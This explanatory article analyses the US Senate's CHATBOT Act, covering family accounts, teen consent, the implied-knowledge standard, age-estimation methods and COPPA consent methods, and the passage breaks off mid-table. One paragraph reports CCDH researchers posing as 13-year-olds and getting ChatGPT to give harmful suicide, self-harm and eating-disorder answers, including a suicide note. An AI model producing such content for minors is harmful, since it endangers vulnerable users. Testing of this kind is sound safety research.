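# Privacy and identity-verification criticism of the CHATBOT Act

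## What the CHATBOT Act would require and where it stands

The CHATBOT Act (S. 4407) is a bill before the US Senate that would give parents control over how their children use AI chatbots, programs such as ChatGPT that hold open-ended conversations. A company that knew a user was under 13 would have to put the child on a parent-managed account, and it would need a parent's permission before a teenager could open an account. Critics on the left and the right say the bill would reduce everyone's privacy. They expect companies to check the age and identity of all users to find the minors, and to store children's private conversations so that parents can read them. Supporters answer that the bill doesn't require age verification and that parents need to see what chatbots tell their children.

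Senator Ted Cruz, the Texas Republican who chairs the Senate Commerce Committee, introduced the *Children’s Health, Advancement, Trust, Boundaries, and Oversight in Technology Act* on 28 April 2026. His co-sponsors were Democrats Brian Schatz of Hawaii and Adam Schiff of California, and Republican John Curtis of Utah. On 5 August the committee approved a substitute that replaced the bill's entire text. Most of the published criticism addresses the April version.

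### Which services the bill covers

The April text of the U.S. Senate's *CHATBOT Act* applies to any public-facing website, online service or app whose primary function is to provide an AI chatbot. It defines a chatbot as AI that accepts a user's input, converses, and gives open-ended answers. That definition covers both general-purpose assistants and companion apps, which simulate a friend or partner, and the text does not distinguish between them. The Information Technology and Innovation Foundation (ITIF), a think tank, objects in *How Policymakers Should (and Shouldn’t) Address Chatbot Safety for Children* (2026) that most chatbot bills treat the two alike, so rules against emotional dependency apply to products that pose little risk of it.

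The bill exempts chatbots that can only do a narrow job. The examples in the definition are customer service, a business's own operations, productivity and analysis tied to source information, internal research and technical assistance. Educational products that mainly teach a subject or skill are also exempt. These exemptions depend on the product rather than how a child uses it, so a general assistant is covered even when a child asks it for help with algebra, while a tutoring app that only teaches algebra is exempt. The words "primary function" would probably also exclude a social network or game that adds a chatbot as a side feature, since its main business is something else, but the text contains no test for deciding such cases.

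All the main duties depend on the company knowing that a user is a minor. Knowledge includes what "objective circumstances" fairly imply, and under a separate clause, nothing in the Act requires a company to verify ages. The age-verification dispute centres on how those two provisions interact.

### Three routes to an account

The CHATBOT Act defines a child as anyone under 13 and a teen as anyone from 13 to 17. A child can use a chatbot only through a family account, which lets a parent set limits and read the child's conversations. A teen needs a parent's consent, and the parent may then also open a family account.

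| Route | What the parent does | Settings | Parent's access to conversations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Child with a family account | Must manage a family account for the child to have access | Start at the most protective level; the parent can change them | Full record, with tools for analysing it |
| Teen with consent and a family account | Consents and opts for a family account | Start at the most protective level; the parent can change them | Full record, with tools for analysing it |
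| Teen with consent only | Consents and opens no family account | The company fixes them at the most protective level | The bill provides none |

The settings in the table are six controls listed in the Senate's April text. A parent can limit the time a minor spends on the chatbot and can switch off notifications, financial transactions, unprompted messages from the chatbot, and rewards such as badges. The parent can also have a label appear at chosen intervals to remind the minor that the chatbot is an AI and not a person. "Most protective" is easy to apply to a switch but harder to apply to a time limit, because the text gives no number of minutes. Each company would have to decide how little time is most protective.

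A family account would also let the parent limit chatbot memory (the stored inputs and personal data that the chatbot uses to write later replies), see the full record of the minor's conversations and activity, and receive an alert when the minor tries to get around a control. Companies would have to offer several preset memory levels that trade protection against the chatbot's effectiveness. The sponsors' one-page summary, the Senate Commerce Committee's *CHATBOT Act*, promises time and memory limits "without impacting chatbot functionality", which is hard to reconcile with the trade-off in the bill.

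The consent-only route gives a teen the most privacy from a parent, but it locks her settings. If the parents of a 17-year-old are happy for her to receive notifications, they can turn them on only by creating a family account, which also gives them access to everything she has written to the chatbot. The duty to lock settings for a consent-only teen covers only the six controls, which do not include memory.

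A company that knows a person is a child must require a family account before the child can use the chatbot at all. The consent rule for teens, however, applies when the teen tries to create an account or profile, so a 15-year-old who used a chatbot without logging in would not trigger it.

The same rules would apply to existing accounts on the day the Act takes effect. The company would have to close any account it knows belongs to a child without a family account or to a teen without parental consent, and delete the personal data. For 90 days after the closure, the user or parent could ask for a copy of that data, where technically feasible. A parent could also withdraw consent later, and the company would then have to suspend, delete or disable the teen's account.

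### What the bill takes from COPPA

Many of these requirements come from the Children's Online Privacy Protection Act of 1998 (COPPA), which requires online services to get a parent's consent before they collect personal information from a child under 13. The CHATBOT Act would extend COPPA's idea of "verifiable parental consent" to users under 18, but only for chatbots. A company that meets COPPA's standard of reasonable efforts to notify a parent and obtain consent would count as complying with the new consent rule, and the bill does not require it to ask a teen or parent for government identification.

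The Senate's April text requires a family account for children under 13 but does not itself require parental consent for them. That requirement comes from COPPA, an older law that the bill leaves in force. The sponsors' summary therefore describes the combined effect of the bill and COPPA when it refers to parental consent for any "minor".

The bill also uses COPPA's definition of personal information in its advertising rule, which bars a company from using the personal data of a user it knows to be a minor to target advertising at that user. The exceptions are fairly wide. A company may show an advertisement in response to the minor's most recent prompt, such as one for running shoes when a teen asks about them. It may also show contextual advertising, which is based on the content of the service rather than the person, and measure how an advertisement performs. If it knows a minor's age,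 it may use the age, but nothing else about the minor, to choose age-appropriate advertisements. This last exception is in tension with another clause, under which data that a company voluntarily collects to comply with the Act may be used only for that purpose. On a plain reading, a company could not use an age it learned through a compliance check to choose advertisements.

### Enforcement, state law and timing

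The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the US consumer protection agency, would enforce the whole Act. The Senate's April text treats a violation like a breach of an FTC rule against unfair or deceptive practices, so the agency could use its existing powers and penalties. State attorneys general could sue in federal court on behalf of their residents, seeking damages or an order to stop the practice, but only under the sections on family accounts and teen consent. Only the FTC could enforce the advertising ban. It is less clear whether states could enforce the rules on controls inside a family account. Those rules have their own section, which the provision on state lawsuits does not mention, but the section on children requires a family account that meets them, so a state could argue that a defective account breaches that section. An attorney general would normally have to notify the FTC before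 suing, and could not sue a company over a violation while an FTC case against it for the same violation is pending. The text does not give parents a right to sue.

The Act would override state law only where the two conflict, and it would not stop a state from giving "greater protection to children". The Future of Privacy Forum's *2026 Chatbot Legislation Tracker* (2026) counts about 126 chatbot bills across 37 states this year. Colorado's HB 1263, by ITIF's account, prohibits points or rewards at unpredictable intervals that encourage engagement, which goes further than letting a parent turn rewards off. The clause on greater protection would preserve a rule of that kind for children. Read literally, it would do less for teenagers, because the Act defines a child as someone under 13. A stricter state rule for 15-year-olds would stand only if it did not conflict with the Act.

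The Act would take effect one year after the president signs it. It would require the National Science Foundation to study how chatbots affect young people's relationships and social needs, but the deadlines in the April draft conflict, with the study due within two years of enactment and the report of its findings due within one. The Government Accountability Office, which audits federal programmes for Congress, would have to report within two years of the Act's taking effect on how many parents had opened family accounts, how well companies were complying and whether each control worked. Firm evidence on the family account would therefore arrive up to three years after enactment.

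### From April to the substitute

When the bill was introduced, Axios' *Congress ramps up bipartisan AI efforts* reported that AI companies had already seen the text and that committee staff expected edits. The staff said they wanted a law that could survive a First Amendment challenge, which many state laws on children's online safety have failed to do.

On 5 August, the Senate Commerce Committee adopted a substitute bill from Cruz, Schatz and Curtis, together with two amendments from Senator Kim, and approved the result by voice vote, according to its announcement, *Commerce Committee Advances Kids Online Safety Legislation*. The announcement describes "unanimous support", which means that the bill passed without a recorded vote, since a voice vote leaves no list of names. The same senators split 15 to 13 on party lines that day over the SCREEN Act, which would make pornography sites identify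 minors and block them.

The largest change in the substitute concerns what chatbots may tell minors. The April text regulated accounts, settings and data and put no duty on companies about the content of a reply. Cruz's remarks at the markup describe four new duties:

- Companies must make reasonable efforts to stop chatbots from presenting obscene material to minors.
- They must make reasonable efforts to stop chatbots from facilitating suicidal ideation in minors.
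- They must refer suicidal children and teens to crisis resources.
- When the minor has a family account, they must also notify the parent.

Descriptions of the suicide provision differ slightly. The Senate Commerce Committee's announcement, *Cruz, Schatz’s CHATBOT Act Advances to the Senate Floor*, says companies would try to prevent chatbots from "materially assisting suicide", which is narrower than facilitating suicidal thoughts. A chatbot that gave instructions would fall under either phrase, but one that merely agreed with a despairing teenager might fall only under the broader one.

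These duties affect privacy. The April text required a company to keep a record and show it to a parent on request. To refer a suicidal teenager to help, a company must also detect that the teenager is suicidal, which requires some automated reading of minors' messages as they come in. The duty to notify a parent applies only to family accounts, so a teen on the consent-only route would get the referral without a parent being notified.

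The bill keeps the April version's core provisions of family accounts, consent for teens and protective defaults. Senator Maria Cantwell, the committee's senior Democrat, said at the markup that parents could still limit time and disable notifications and rewards (Liu, 2026, *Senate Committee Advances Four Bills Aimed at Protecting Children Online*). Neither Cruz's remarks nor the announcement describes a change to the provisions that trouble privacy critics most, which are the knowledge standard, the clause on age verification and parents' access to conversations. Neither mentions the ban on targeted advertising, which the sponsors had promoted in April. Senator Edward Markey's Youth AI Privacy Act, which the committee approved at the same session, would ban all advertising to minors on chatbots.

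The bill now needs a vote of the full Senate. Modern Action's *CHATBOT Act*, which tracks the bill, lists the committee's order to report it favourably with a substitute as the latest action. The Center for Countering Digital Hate, or CCDH (2026), a campaign group that supports the bill, noted on 28 August that the bill had no lead sponsor in the House. The bill will lapse if it does not pass both chambers before the 119th Congress ends on 3 January 2027.

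### The KIDS Act and the GUARD Act

Representative Guthrie introduced the House's own package, the *Kids Internet and Digital Safety Act* (U.S. House of Representatives, 2026), or KIDS Act, in March, and the House passed it in late June. It combines many proposals on children's online safety, including some on chatbots. By ITIF's account, it includes the SAFE BOTS Act, which excludes shopping assistants on retail sites, and the AWARE Act, which directs the FTC to publish educational material on using chatbots responsibly. It also requires chatbots to refer users who show signs of suicidal thinking to crisis services. The 26 June text (U.S. House of Representatives, 2026) generally defines a minor as a person under 17, so a 17-year-old whom the Senate bill protects would ordinarily count as an adult under the House bill. Several senators have dismissed the House package as "toothless", according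 to Law360's *Senate Version Of Kids' Online Safety Legislation Clears Panel*. Cruz said at the August markup that he would seek passage on the Senate floor while negotiating with the House, and the result of those talks could differ from both bills.

The GUARD Act causes more confusion because it would directly require age verification, which critics fear the CHATBOT Act would require indirectly. Senator Josh Hawley, a Missouri Republican, introduced it in October 2025. In the version that the U.S. Senate (2026) printed in May, the official title begins with a requirement for AI chatbots "to implement age verification measures". ITIF says the bill is meant to verify age on companion chatbots to keep minors off them entirely. The CHATBOT Act would let minors in with a parent's involvement, and it disclaims any requirement to verify age. The two bills also have different enforcers. The Justice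 Department and state attorneys general would enforce the GUARD Act, as PYMNTS reported, with no leading role for the FTC.

An objection to compulsory age checks therefore applies directly to the GUARD Act. The CHATBOT Act does not require such checks, so critics who raise the objection against it must also argue that companies would adopt them to protect themselves, which may well be true. The timing also made the bills harder to tell apart. Roll Call's report on the GUARD Act's committee vote noted that Cruz had introduced his own chatbot bill earlier the same week.

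A second bill, H.R. 7985, is also listed as the CHATBOT Act in PolicySoup's *H.R. 7985 (119th) Congressional Activities*. It reached the House in March 2026 and concerns chatbots that offer professional services without a licence. ITIF says "the CHATBOT Act" would ban chatbots from implying that they hold a professional licence. That ban matches the House bill's subject but does not appear in the April text of S. 4407.

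### Critics and supporters

Groups that seldom work together oppose the bill. Conservative Ladies of America, an activist group, argues that it would create a federal identity and surveillance system. The Electronic Frontier Foundation (EFF), a digital civil liberties group, objects to the government prescribing how families supervise their teenagers. Mullin (2026) makes the EFF's case in *The CHATBOT Act Forces One Parenting Model On Every Family*, which appeared five days before the committee adopted the substitute. Reason Foundation, a libertarian think tank, argues in *The Senate’s CHATBOT Act could undermine privacy and free speech* that platforms would have to collect more sensitive data about their users, and it also raises First Amendment objections.

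Before the markup, the Computer & Communications Industry Association, a technology trade group, warned in *Senate Commerce Committee to Markup Several Bills Aimed at Online Safety* (2026) that the bills replace parents' discretion with prescriptive federal mandates. ITIF calls the CHATBOT Act flawed but praises its reliance on parents. It would prefer an optional setting on a child's device that tells apps the user is underage, so that chatbot companies would not have to collect any more information.

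The supporters are just as mixed. The Senate Commerce Committee's April release, *Cruz, Schatz, Curtis, Schiff Introduce New Bill Giving Parents Control*, lists 23 organisations, including the American Federation of Teachers, a labour union; the America First Policy Institute, a think tank aligned with President Trump; the American Counseling Association; and Encode AI, which campaigns for AI safety. The committee's August list has 18. The Abundance Institute and the Ethics & Religious Liberty Commission of the Southern Baptist Convention are among the five missing, though the shorter list does not necessarily mean that any group withdrew its support.

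CCDH offers the most concrete evidence on this side. Its researchers opened ChatGPT accounts posing as 13-year-olds, entered 60 harmful prompts and collected 1,200 responses. Of these, 53 per cent contained harmful content about suicide and self-harm, eating disorders or substance abuse, and one was a suicide note for a fictional teenager. The researchers chose the prompts to probe for failures, so the figure does not estimate how often 13-year-olds encounter such content in ordinary use, but it does show that ChatGPT could give such answers to an account registered to a minor. This supports the substitute's new duties on suicide more directly than it supports the family account, because the researchers did not test whether a parent's oversight would have changed the responses.

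## How a chatbot company would decide who is under 18

The amount of age-checking the CHATBOT Act would cause depends on what counts as knowing that a user is a minor. Section 2(6) of the U.S. Senate's April text treats knowledge "fairly implied on the basis of objective circumstances" the same as actual knowledge, and section 7 sets out how an enforcer should later judge what a company knew.

The implied-knowledge wording was still in the draft two days before the committee voted. The Computer & Communications Industry Association (CCIA, 2026) quoted it in a letter of 3 August and asked the senators to delete it. CCIA also referred to a "stated intent not to require age assurance", which suggests that the clause disclaiming age verification was still there too. The committee modified the substitute before adopting it, so it may have changed either provision.

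According to CCIA's letter, recent revisions had removed the "primary function" limit, so the bill could now cover a social network that offers a chatbot as a secondary feature. Many social networks already hold a birth date for every user.

### From sign-up to knowledge

Suppose a 15-year-old tries to open an account. The company sees an email address, perhaps a phone number, and a date of birth if it asks for one. If she enters her real birth date, the company has actual knowledge that she is a teen, and it must notify a parent and get consent before opening the account. If she enters a birth date in 1990, the company has no information at that point showing that the date is false.

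Evidence then builds up as she uses the chatbot. She asks for help with ninth-grade algebra, which proves little, since parents and teachers ask for the same help. Later she writes that she is 15, which is much stronger evidence, although people also write fiction and jokes. If her mother then emails customer support to complain about the account, the company would struggle to deny that it knew she was under 18.

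Under section 7(a), the FTC or a state attorney general judging whether a company knew a user was a minor must rely on "competent and reliable evidence". They must also weigh the totality of circumstances, including whether a reasonable and prudent person in the company's position would have known that the individual was a minor. CCIA worries that enforcers might count aggregate information about a service's users as knowledge. The wording of section 7(a) suggests otherwise, because it refers to "the individual", and a survey showing that a tenth of a company's users are minors doesn't identify any of them. Such a survey could still hurt a company that claimed to have assumed all its users were adults.

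The April text leaves open the harder question of whether a company knows what only its software has read. Perhaps no employee saw the message in which the girl gave her age. The company would say that it didn't know her age, and an enforcer would reply that implied knowledge is meant to cover exactly this case. The crisis-referral duty in the substitute that the Senate Commerce Committee approved probably strengthens the enforcer's argument, because that duty depends on software that reads messages. A company that can detect a suicidal message would find it hard to argue that it couldn't detect a statement such as "I'm in eighth grade".

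The family-account duty for children covers access, so it applies whenever the company learns a child's age. The consent rule for teens covers opening an account, and the April text has no express rule for a teen who signs up with a false birth date after the Act takes effect and whose real age the company discovers months later. An enforcer could argue that the company must still get consent, but on a literal reading it doesn't have to. Under that reading, most of the pressure to check teens' ages would fall at sign-up, when the company has no conversations to analyse.

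### Where the standard comes from

The Federal Trade Commission Act already uses the phrase "knowledge fairly implied on the basis of objective circumstances" to test whether a company knew the law. The FTC can seek civil penalties from a company that broke one of its rules if the company knew, or should fairly be taken to have known, that the rule prohibited what it did. The CHATBOT Act would use the same phrase to test whether a company knew a particular user's age, so the FTC's older penalty cases offer little guidance on how much evidence of age is enough.

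COPPA is a closer comparison, though its standard is narrower. It applies to services directed at children and to services with actual knowledge that a user is under 13. In 2019 the operators of Musical.ly, the app that became TikTok, paid $5.7 million to settle FTC allegations that they had collected children's data without consent. The FTC pointed to thousands of complaints from parents and to profiles in which users gave their age. YouTube paid $170 million the same year, after the FTC and New York's attorney general cited YouTube's sales pitches to toy companies about its popularity with children. In both cases the companies already had the evidence, and the FTC did not need to argue that they should have asked users for identification.

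The Kids Online Safety Act (KOSA) inside the House package uses a different standard, "knows or should have known". The ACLU's *Oppose the Kids Internet and Digital Safety Act (KIDS Act)* (2026), a letter from the civil liberties group to House members, criticises this standard because courts and regulators could decide after the fact that a platform should have known a user's age, so checking ages is the only sure way to avoid liability. "Should have known" can imply that a company ought to have investigated. The Senate's test is what a prudent person "would have known" in the circumstances, which is easier to read as limited to the facts the company already had. Without the disclaimers in section 7(b), however, a court might treat the two phrases alike because their wording is so close.

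### What the disclaimers rule out

Under Section 7(b), nothing in the Act requires a company to implement "an age gating or age verification functionality" or to collect age data that it isn't "already collecting in the normal course of business". An age gate is a screen that asks for a birth date and turns away people who are too young, so a company would not even have to ask users how old they are.

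The disclaimers expressly cover the judgement about knowledge under section 7(a), which is the supporters' best answer to the critics. An enforcer could not argue that a company knew a user was under 18 just because a prudent company would have asked for a driving licence and this one didn't. Implied knowledge, read together with section 7(b), means drawing the obvious conclusion from facts the company already has, and it creates no duty to look for more.

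This protection is incomplete because the second disclaimer limits the collection of age data but does not address the analysis of data a company already holds. Chatbot companies store a great deal of conversation, much of it revealing. An enforcer could argue that a prudent company would have noticed what its users had written, even if it had no duty to collect anything new. The company could respond that software for estimating age is itself an "age verification functionality", but the April text does not define that term, and many in the industry distinguish verification from estimation.

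The bill also has no safe harbour for a company that tries to identify minors and misses some. The reasonable-efforts clause covers parental consent but not the identification of minors, so the company would have to defend its judgement case by case. CCIA wants companies to have a chance to fix violations before enforcement begins, which the April text doesn't provide.

The GUARD Act, Hawley's competing bill, would mandate age verification. According to Biometric Update's *US lawmakers move to restrict AI chatbots used by kids*, companies could not treat a shared IP address or device identifier as sufficient proof that a user is an adult. They would still be liable if they hired an outside firm to do the checks. Reason Foundation headed its analysis of the CHATBOT Act with the claim that age verification "would be a precondition for access". This is wrong about the text of that bill, S. 4407,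 but describes the GUARD Act fairly well.

### The argument from one-way liability

Most of the critics accept that the bill doesn't explicitly require age verification. In *Online safety bills need work to protect privacy, reduce compliance burdens*, the National Taxpayers Union, which campaigns for lower taxes, concedes that the text doesn't require government IDs, but it expects companies to ask for them out of fear. According to CADE's *Center for Democracy & Technology urges Senators to rethink approach*, the Center for Democracy & Technology, a digital rights group, calls the bill less restrictive than the GUARD Act but says that it encourages age verification through "a constructive knowledge standard". Constructive knowledge is knowledge that the law attributes to someone whether or not they had it.

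The argument is that the Act punishes only one of the two mistakes a company can make about age. A company that treats a 15-year-old as an adult may face a penalty, and an enforcer will decide with hindsight whether the signs were clear enough. Treating a 30-year-old as a teenager breaks no rule in the Act and gives the 30-year-old no claim under it. A cautious company will therefore treat adults as teenagers more often, and will ask users whose age is unclear for proof. EFF adds that a company must identify who is under 13, who is a teenager and who is a parent. Its letter to the committee, *Concerns with the SCREEN Act, KOSA, the Youth AI Privacy Act* (2026), concludes that if companies must reliably identify teenagers, they will ask adults to prove that they are adults.

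The asymmetry exists within the Act, but companies have other reasons to limit age checks. Adults who have to scan their faces before asking for a recipe may go to a competitor. Some states restrict the collection of face data, and Illinois lets people sue companies that violate its rules. An age-check database is also a target for hackers. For a paid service, the cost of checking too much could be large.

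A knowledge standard also gives companies a reason to avoid learning users' ages. If a company breaks the law only when it knows that a user is a minor, anything it learns about age adds to its legal risk. In its criticism of KOSA, CCIA argues that companies that build safety features will probably have to gather data on users' ages, which increases their liability, while companies that don't build them can escape it. This is in tension with the claim earlier in the same letter that knowledge standards force companies to verify ages, but both can be true of different companies. A small start-up that keeps few records might reasonably decide not to ask about age. A company with hundreds of millions of users and years of their conversations could not credibly claim ignorance, and would probably want a system for telling minors from adults.

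CCIA proposes deleting the words on implied knowledge, which would reduce the pressure on companies to check users' ages. It would also give them more incentive to ignore fairly obvious signs that a user is under 18, because they could do so as long as nobody had told them the user's age.

EFF prefers that all users get the same privacy protections, so that nobody's age matters. A company could meet some of the bill's provisions this way, by ending targeted advertising and switching off badges for everyone. But it could not meet the parental consent requirement, because no universal setting can replace a parent's permission for a particular 15-year-old.

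A company could also refuse everyone it knows to be under 18. It would then not need consent forms or family accounts, and for a small company this might be the cheapest way to comply. It would still have to decide which users are under 18. ITIF makes the same objection to outright bans on minors, which it says require services to check the ages of all their users.

### What a violation could cost

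Reason Foundation says that penalties exceeding $50,000 per violation would push companies towards the most intensive forms of verification. That figure is accurate as a maximum, since the FTC's inflation-adjusted ceiling for breaches of its rules, which would also apply to the Act, was $53,088 per violation in 2025. Courts set the actual amount based on factors including the company's culpability, past conduct and ability to pay. Musical.ly's $5.7 million settlement would equal the 2025 maximum for about 107 violations, though the app had tens of millions of American accounts.

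The figure also applies only to FTC enforcement. The April text gives state attorneys general no fixed sum per violation, and damages might be hard to prove when a teenager used a chatbot without permission and came to no harm.

A company's lawyers would still look at the maximum, because they cannot know which cases the FTC will bring or how it will count violations. If each minor's account counts as a separate violation, a large service's theoretical liability would be enormous. Reason's number might therefore worry a company, even though it is a poor estimate of what the company would pay.

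### Four ways to tell someone's age

The least invasive method is to ask users their age. This costs almost nothing and requires no document, but as ITIF notes, users can easily lie. Under the CHATBOT Act, a truthful answer would still give the company actual knowledge of the user's age, and a false one would give it some defence, at least until other evidence contradicted the answer.

Behavioural age prediction infers age from how someone uses an account. A company trains software on accounts whose owners' ages it knows, then uses it to find similar patterns in other accounts. The inputs can include the hours a person is active, how old the account is and what the person talks about. The method's main advantage for privacy is that users don't have to hand over anything extra. But the software profiles every account, including those of adults who never learn they were assessed. It also works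 badly at sign-up, when there is no behaviour to study.

Face-based estimation predicts a person's age from a selfie or short video, without needing a name. The National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the federal agency that tests such software, reported in 2024 that the best algorithm was off by an average of 3.1 years on a large set of visa photographs, down from 4.3 years for the best algorithm in its 2014 test. NIST also found that errors were almost always larger for women's faces than for men's. Newer algorithms are probably more accurate, but even an average error of two years is a problem when a company has to decide whether someone is 17 or 18.

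Companies deal with the problem by adding a buffer. A service that wants to keep out people under 18 might let through only those who look at least 25 and ask the rest for further proof. ITIF cites a positive rate of 99.3 per cent for 13- to 17-year-olds for Yoti, a large supplier of age estimation. That rate is high because of the buffer: Yoti has published it as the share of these teenagers whom its software correctly places under 25. It does not measure how often the software can tell 17-year-olds from 18-year-olds. A company that used the same threshold would stop nearly all teenagers, but also most adults in their early twenties.

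A document check compares the user with a passport or driving licence, usually using a selfie. It gives the strongest evidence of a birth date, but it reveals the person's identity to the service or its contractor. ITIF points out that not all adults have government IDs. The check also only establishes who opened the account, so a teenager who borrows her brother's account gets past it.

EFF objects that documents reveal more than a company needs and that age estimation "inevitably makes mistakes". Both points are true, which is why companies increasingly combine the methods. They give everyone a light check, then a heavier one if the first leaves doubt about the person's age.

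### What companies already do

Many chatbots already have a minimum age. EFF says that Microsoft Copilot, Google Gemini and ChatGPT do not allow children under 13, and that Anthropic does not allow anyone under 18 to use Claude. The statement about Gemini is too broad, because Google began offering it to younger children in 2025 through parent-managed Family Link accounts. A minimum age in the terms of service is a weak barrier if the company relies on users to tell the truth about their age.

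In 2026, OpenAI announced that ChatGPT would predict users' ages from "behavioral and account-level signals" (quoted by ITIF), such as the age of the account and the times of day when the user is active. Users it predicts are minors get an "under-18 experience" that filters some content. Most adults therefore never have to show their faces, but those mistaken for minors must take a selfie to prove their age or accept the restrictions.

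Google announced a similar system for its American users in 2025, using signals such as their searches and the videos they watch. Character.AI, a service for conversations with invented characters, said in October 2025 that it would end open-ended chat for under-18s and introduce its own model for estimating age, along with outside verification tools. In December 2025, Anthropic said that its software flags users who say in a conversation that they are under 18, and that it closes accounts it confirms belong to minors. ITIF reports that Meta bars teens from its AI characters unless a parent approves.

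Several of the largest companies adopted these age-prediction systems before Congress had passed anything, which weakens the critics' claim about cause and effect. The companies were already under pressure from lawsuits, state laws and bad publicity, and the CHATBOT Act would add to it. The Act would also demand more of companies that have these systems. Once OpenAI's software has labelled an account as probably a minor's, OpenAI possesses that information. Section 7(b) protects a company from having to collect new data, but it doesn't allow the company to ignore a label it has already produced.

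OpenAI nevertheless supports the bill. The Daily Signal quotes a statement calling it a strong step that reflects many provisions OpenAI had advanced with Common Sense Media, a children's advocacy group, for a proposed California law. A company that has already paid for age prediction has less to lose from a law that rewards it. CCIA warns that age and parental verification systems burden smaller businesses and new entrants most, which would give an established company another reason not to object to the bill.

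### A worked example

Suppose a chatbot has 1,000,000 accounts, 100,000 of which belong to minors, and the company uses an age-prediction system that correctly flags 90 per cent of the minors and wrongly flags 5 per cent of the adults. These rates are invented for illustration. The system would flag 90,000 minors and miss 10,000. It would also flag 45,000 of the 900,000 adults. One in three of the 135,000 people flagged would therefore be an adult, even though the system wrongly flags only one adult in twenty, because there are nine times as many adults as minors.

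Suppose the company's lawyers find 10,000 missed minors too many. The company can lower the level of suspicion at which the system flags someone, which catches more minors and more adults together. A stricter setting might look like this:

| | First setting | Stricter setting |
|---|---|---|
| Share of minors caught | 90% | 98% |
| Minors missed | 10,000 | 2,000 |
| Share of adults wrongly flagged | 5% | 15% |
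| Adults wrongly flagged | 45,000 | 135,000 |
| Adults as a share of everyone flagged | 33% | 58% |

Catching another 8,000 minors means that another 90,000 adults lose unrestricted access, about eleven for each minor. If the one-way liability argument is right, companies would gradually move towards the right-hand column, and nothing in the April text would stop them.

To prove a violation for any of the 10,000 minors missed at the first setting, an enforcer would have to show that the company knew, or that the circumstances fairly implied, that the user was a minor. Most of the missed accounts probably look like adults' accounts, which is why the system missed them. Suppose that 300 of the minors had written their age in a conversation or had a parent who complained. If only those 300 counted as violations, the maximum penalty, at $53,088 each, would be about $15.9 million. If all 10,000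 counted, it would be about $531 million. A company could reduce its risk more by following up complaints and stated ages than by demanding documents from everybody.

Age-prediction systems usually produce a score, and the company chooses the threshold for flagging an account. That choice could itself become evidence against the company, however. If it flagged only accounts that were at least 95 per cent likely to belong to minors, an enforcer might argue that a prudent person would not have ignored those at 90 per cent. The April text does not set a probability at which a company is considered to know that a user is a minor.

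The 45,000 adults would be worse off than adults wrongly flagged on ChatGPT now, whom OpenAI can leave in the filtered version indefinitely. Under the CHATBOT Act, a person whom the company believes to be 16 needs a parent's consent to open an account. That makes no sense for a 40-year-old, who would have to prove her age or go without an account. A company that acted on its flags would therefore need a second check, probably a selfie first and a document if that failed.

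A staged system would ask 135,000 people for proof at the first setting, while a document check at sign-up would ask a million. Critics who predict that all adults would have to identify themselves assume that companies would choose universal checks. Existing systems suggest that large companies prefer staged checks, which cost less and lose fewer customers. A staged system still causes a real loss of privacy, because it profiles every adult and requires proof from some of them, but Reason Foundation overstates that loss when it says that adults "would be required to surrender" identifying information.

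### Age signals from the device or app store

Chatbot companies would have much less reason to work out which users are minors if phones signaled this to chatbots. ITIF prefers a device setting it calls a "child flag". A parent would switch it on once, and apps and websites with age-restricted content would have to check for it. Adults would not need to do or reveal anything. ITIF designed the flag to block children from restricted material, but a chatbot could also use it to send a child to the family-account page.

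Under the CHATBOT Act's knowledge standard, a company that received the flag could hardly claim not to know that the user was a minor. The absence of a flag would prove much less, because the parents may not have set one, or the child may be using a shared family computer. An implied-knowledge standard would still apply to those children, so companies would still have some pressure to look for other signs of age, though less than without the flag. Congress could reduce that pressure further by letting companies rely on the signal unless they had specific evidence against it. The April text has no such provision.

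App-store bills are more demanding. The App Store Accountability Act, a separate proposal in Congress, would require app stores to verify users' ages and pass an age category to the apps. One check would cover every app on the phone, but adults would also have to go through it to use the store. The Taxpayers Protection Alliance's *Coalition Warns KOSA and ASAA Would Endanger Privacy and Enable Censorship* (2026) argues that this would expose Americans' personal information to cybercriminals. If a few stores checked ages instead of thousands of apps, fewer companies would hold the data, but each would be a more attractive target.

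California's Digital Age Assurance Act, as signed in October 2025, requires operating systems, from January 2027, to ask for a user's age or birth date during device setup and send apps an age bracket. The account holder enters the information and doesn't have to provide a document. A developer that receives this signal counts as having actual knowledge of the user's age range. If the law operates as signed, chatbot apps in California will receive age data in the normal course of business whether or not Congress acts, so the bill's disclaimer on collecting new data would do little for them. A chatbot opened in a web browser might receive no signal, and its operator would then have to judge the user's age from what they type.

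## How parents would prove who they are, and what happens to the documents

If a chatbot company knows that a person signing up is 15, the CHATBOT Act would require it to get a parent's permission before opening the account. The company would then have to find a parent and decide whether the adult who responds is really the teenager's parent. Reason Foundation calls the bill vague on how to verify that relationship. EFF points out that every family with a teenager would have to go through this process, including families that don't want a family account.

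Section 4 of the U.S. Senate's April text sets out the procedure. In remarks the Senate Commerce Committee published in August, Cruz said the bill would still require parental consent for teen accounts. Neither his remarks nor the committee's announcement mentions a change to the clauses on identification, reasonable efforts or the retention of identity data.

### From the sign-up page to the parent

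The company usually has to start with the teenager, because she is its only contact. It asks for her mother's email address or phone number, then tells the mother directly that her daughter has tried to open an account. The April text doesn't specify what else this notice must contain. A company would probably adapt the notice it already sends about younger children under the COPPA Rule, the FTC regulation that implements COPPA. EdLaw's *Notice, verifiable parental consent, review rights and conditioning* reproduces the regulation as it stood on 1 September 2026. Under the COPPA Rule, the notice must cover what information the company plans to collect, how it will use it and who else might receive it. If the parent doesn't consent within a reasonable time, the company must delete the contact details.

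The mother then consents by whichever method the company provides, and the company must offer her a family account as part of the same process. Before she creates one, the company has to explain each control and how to change it. If she declines the family account, she can still open one later. If she ignores the message, her daughter gets no account.

If the mother later withdraws her consent, the company can choose whether to suspend, delete or otherwise disable the account, and the April text sets no deadline.

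The process is vulnerable because a child supplies the parent's contact details. If she gives a second email address of her own, the notice goes to her, and she may be able to approve her own account, depending on the consent method.

### What each consent method proves

The COPPA Rule requires a consent method to be "reasonably calculated" to ensure that the person consenting is the child's parent, and it lists methods that meet this standard. The FTC's *Children's Online Privacy Protection Rule* (2025) amended the list, and the National Law Review identifies three additions: knowledge questions, a photo ID matched to the parent's face, and a text message with a further confirming step. Companies had until 22 April 2026 to comply.

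The FTC had already approved face matching in 2015 on an application from a company called Riyo, according to the law firm Winston & Strawn's *FTC Approves Facial Recognition for Parental Consent Under COPPA* (2015). The Future of Privacy Forum's *The State of Play* (2021) describes the information that several of the older methods collect from parents.

| Method | What the parent hands over | Evidence of adulthood | Evidence of identity |
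|---|---|---|---|
| Signed form sent by post, fax or scan | Name, signature, contact details | Very weak | Weak |
| Payment card used in a transaction | Card number and billing details | Fair, though some teens have cards | Fair, if the bank checks the name |
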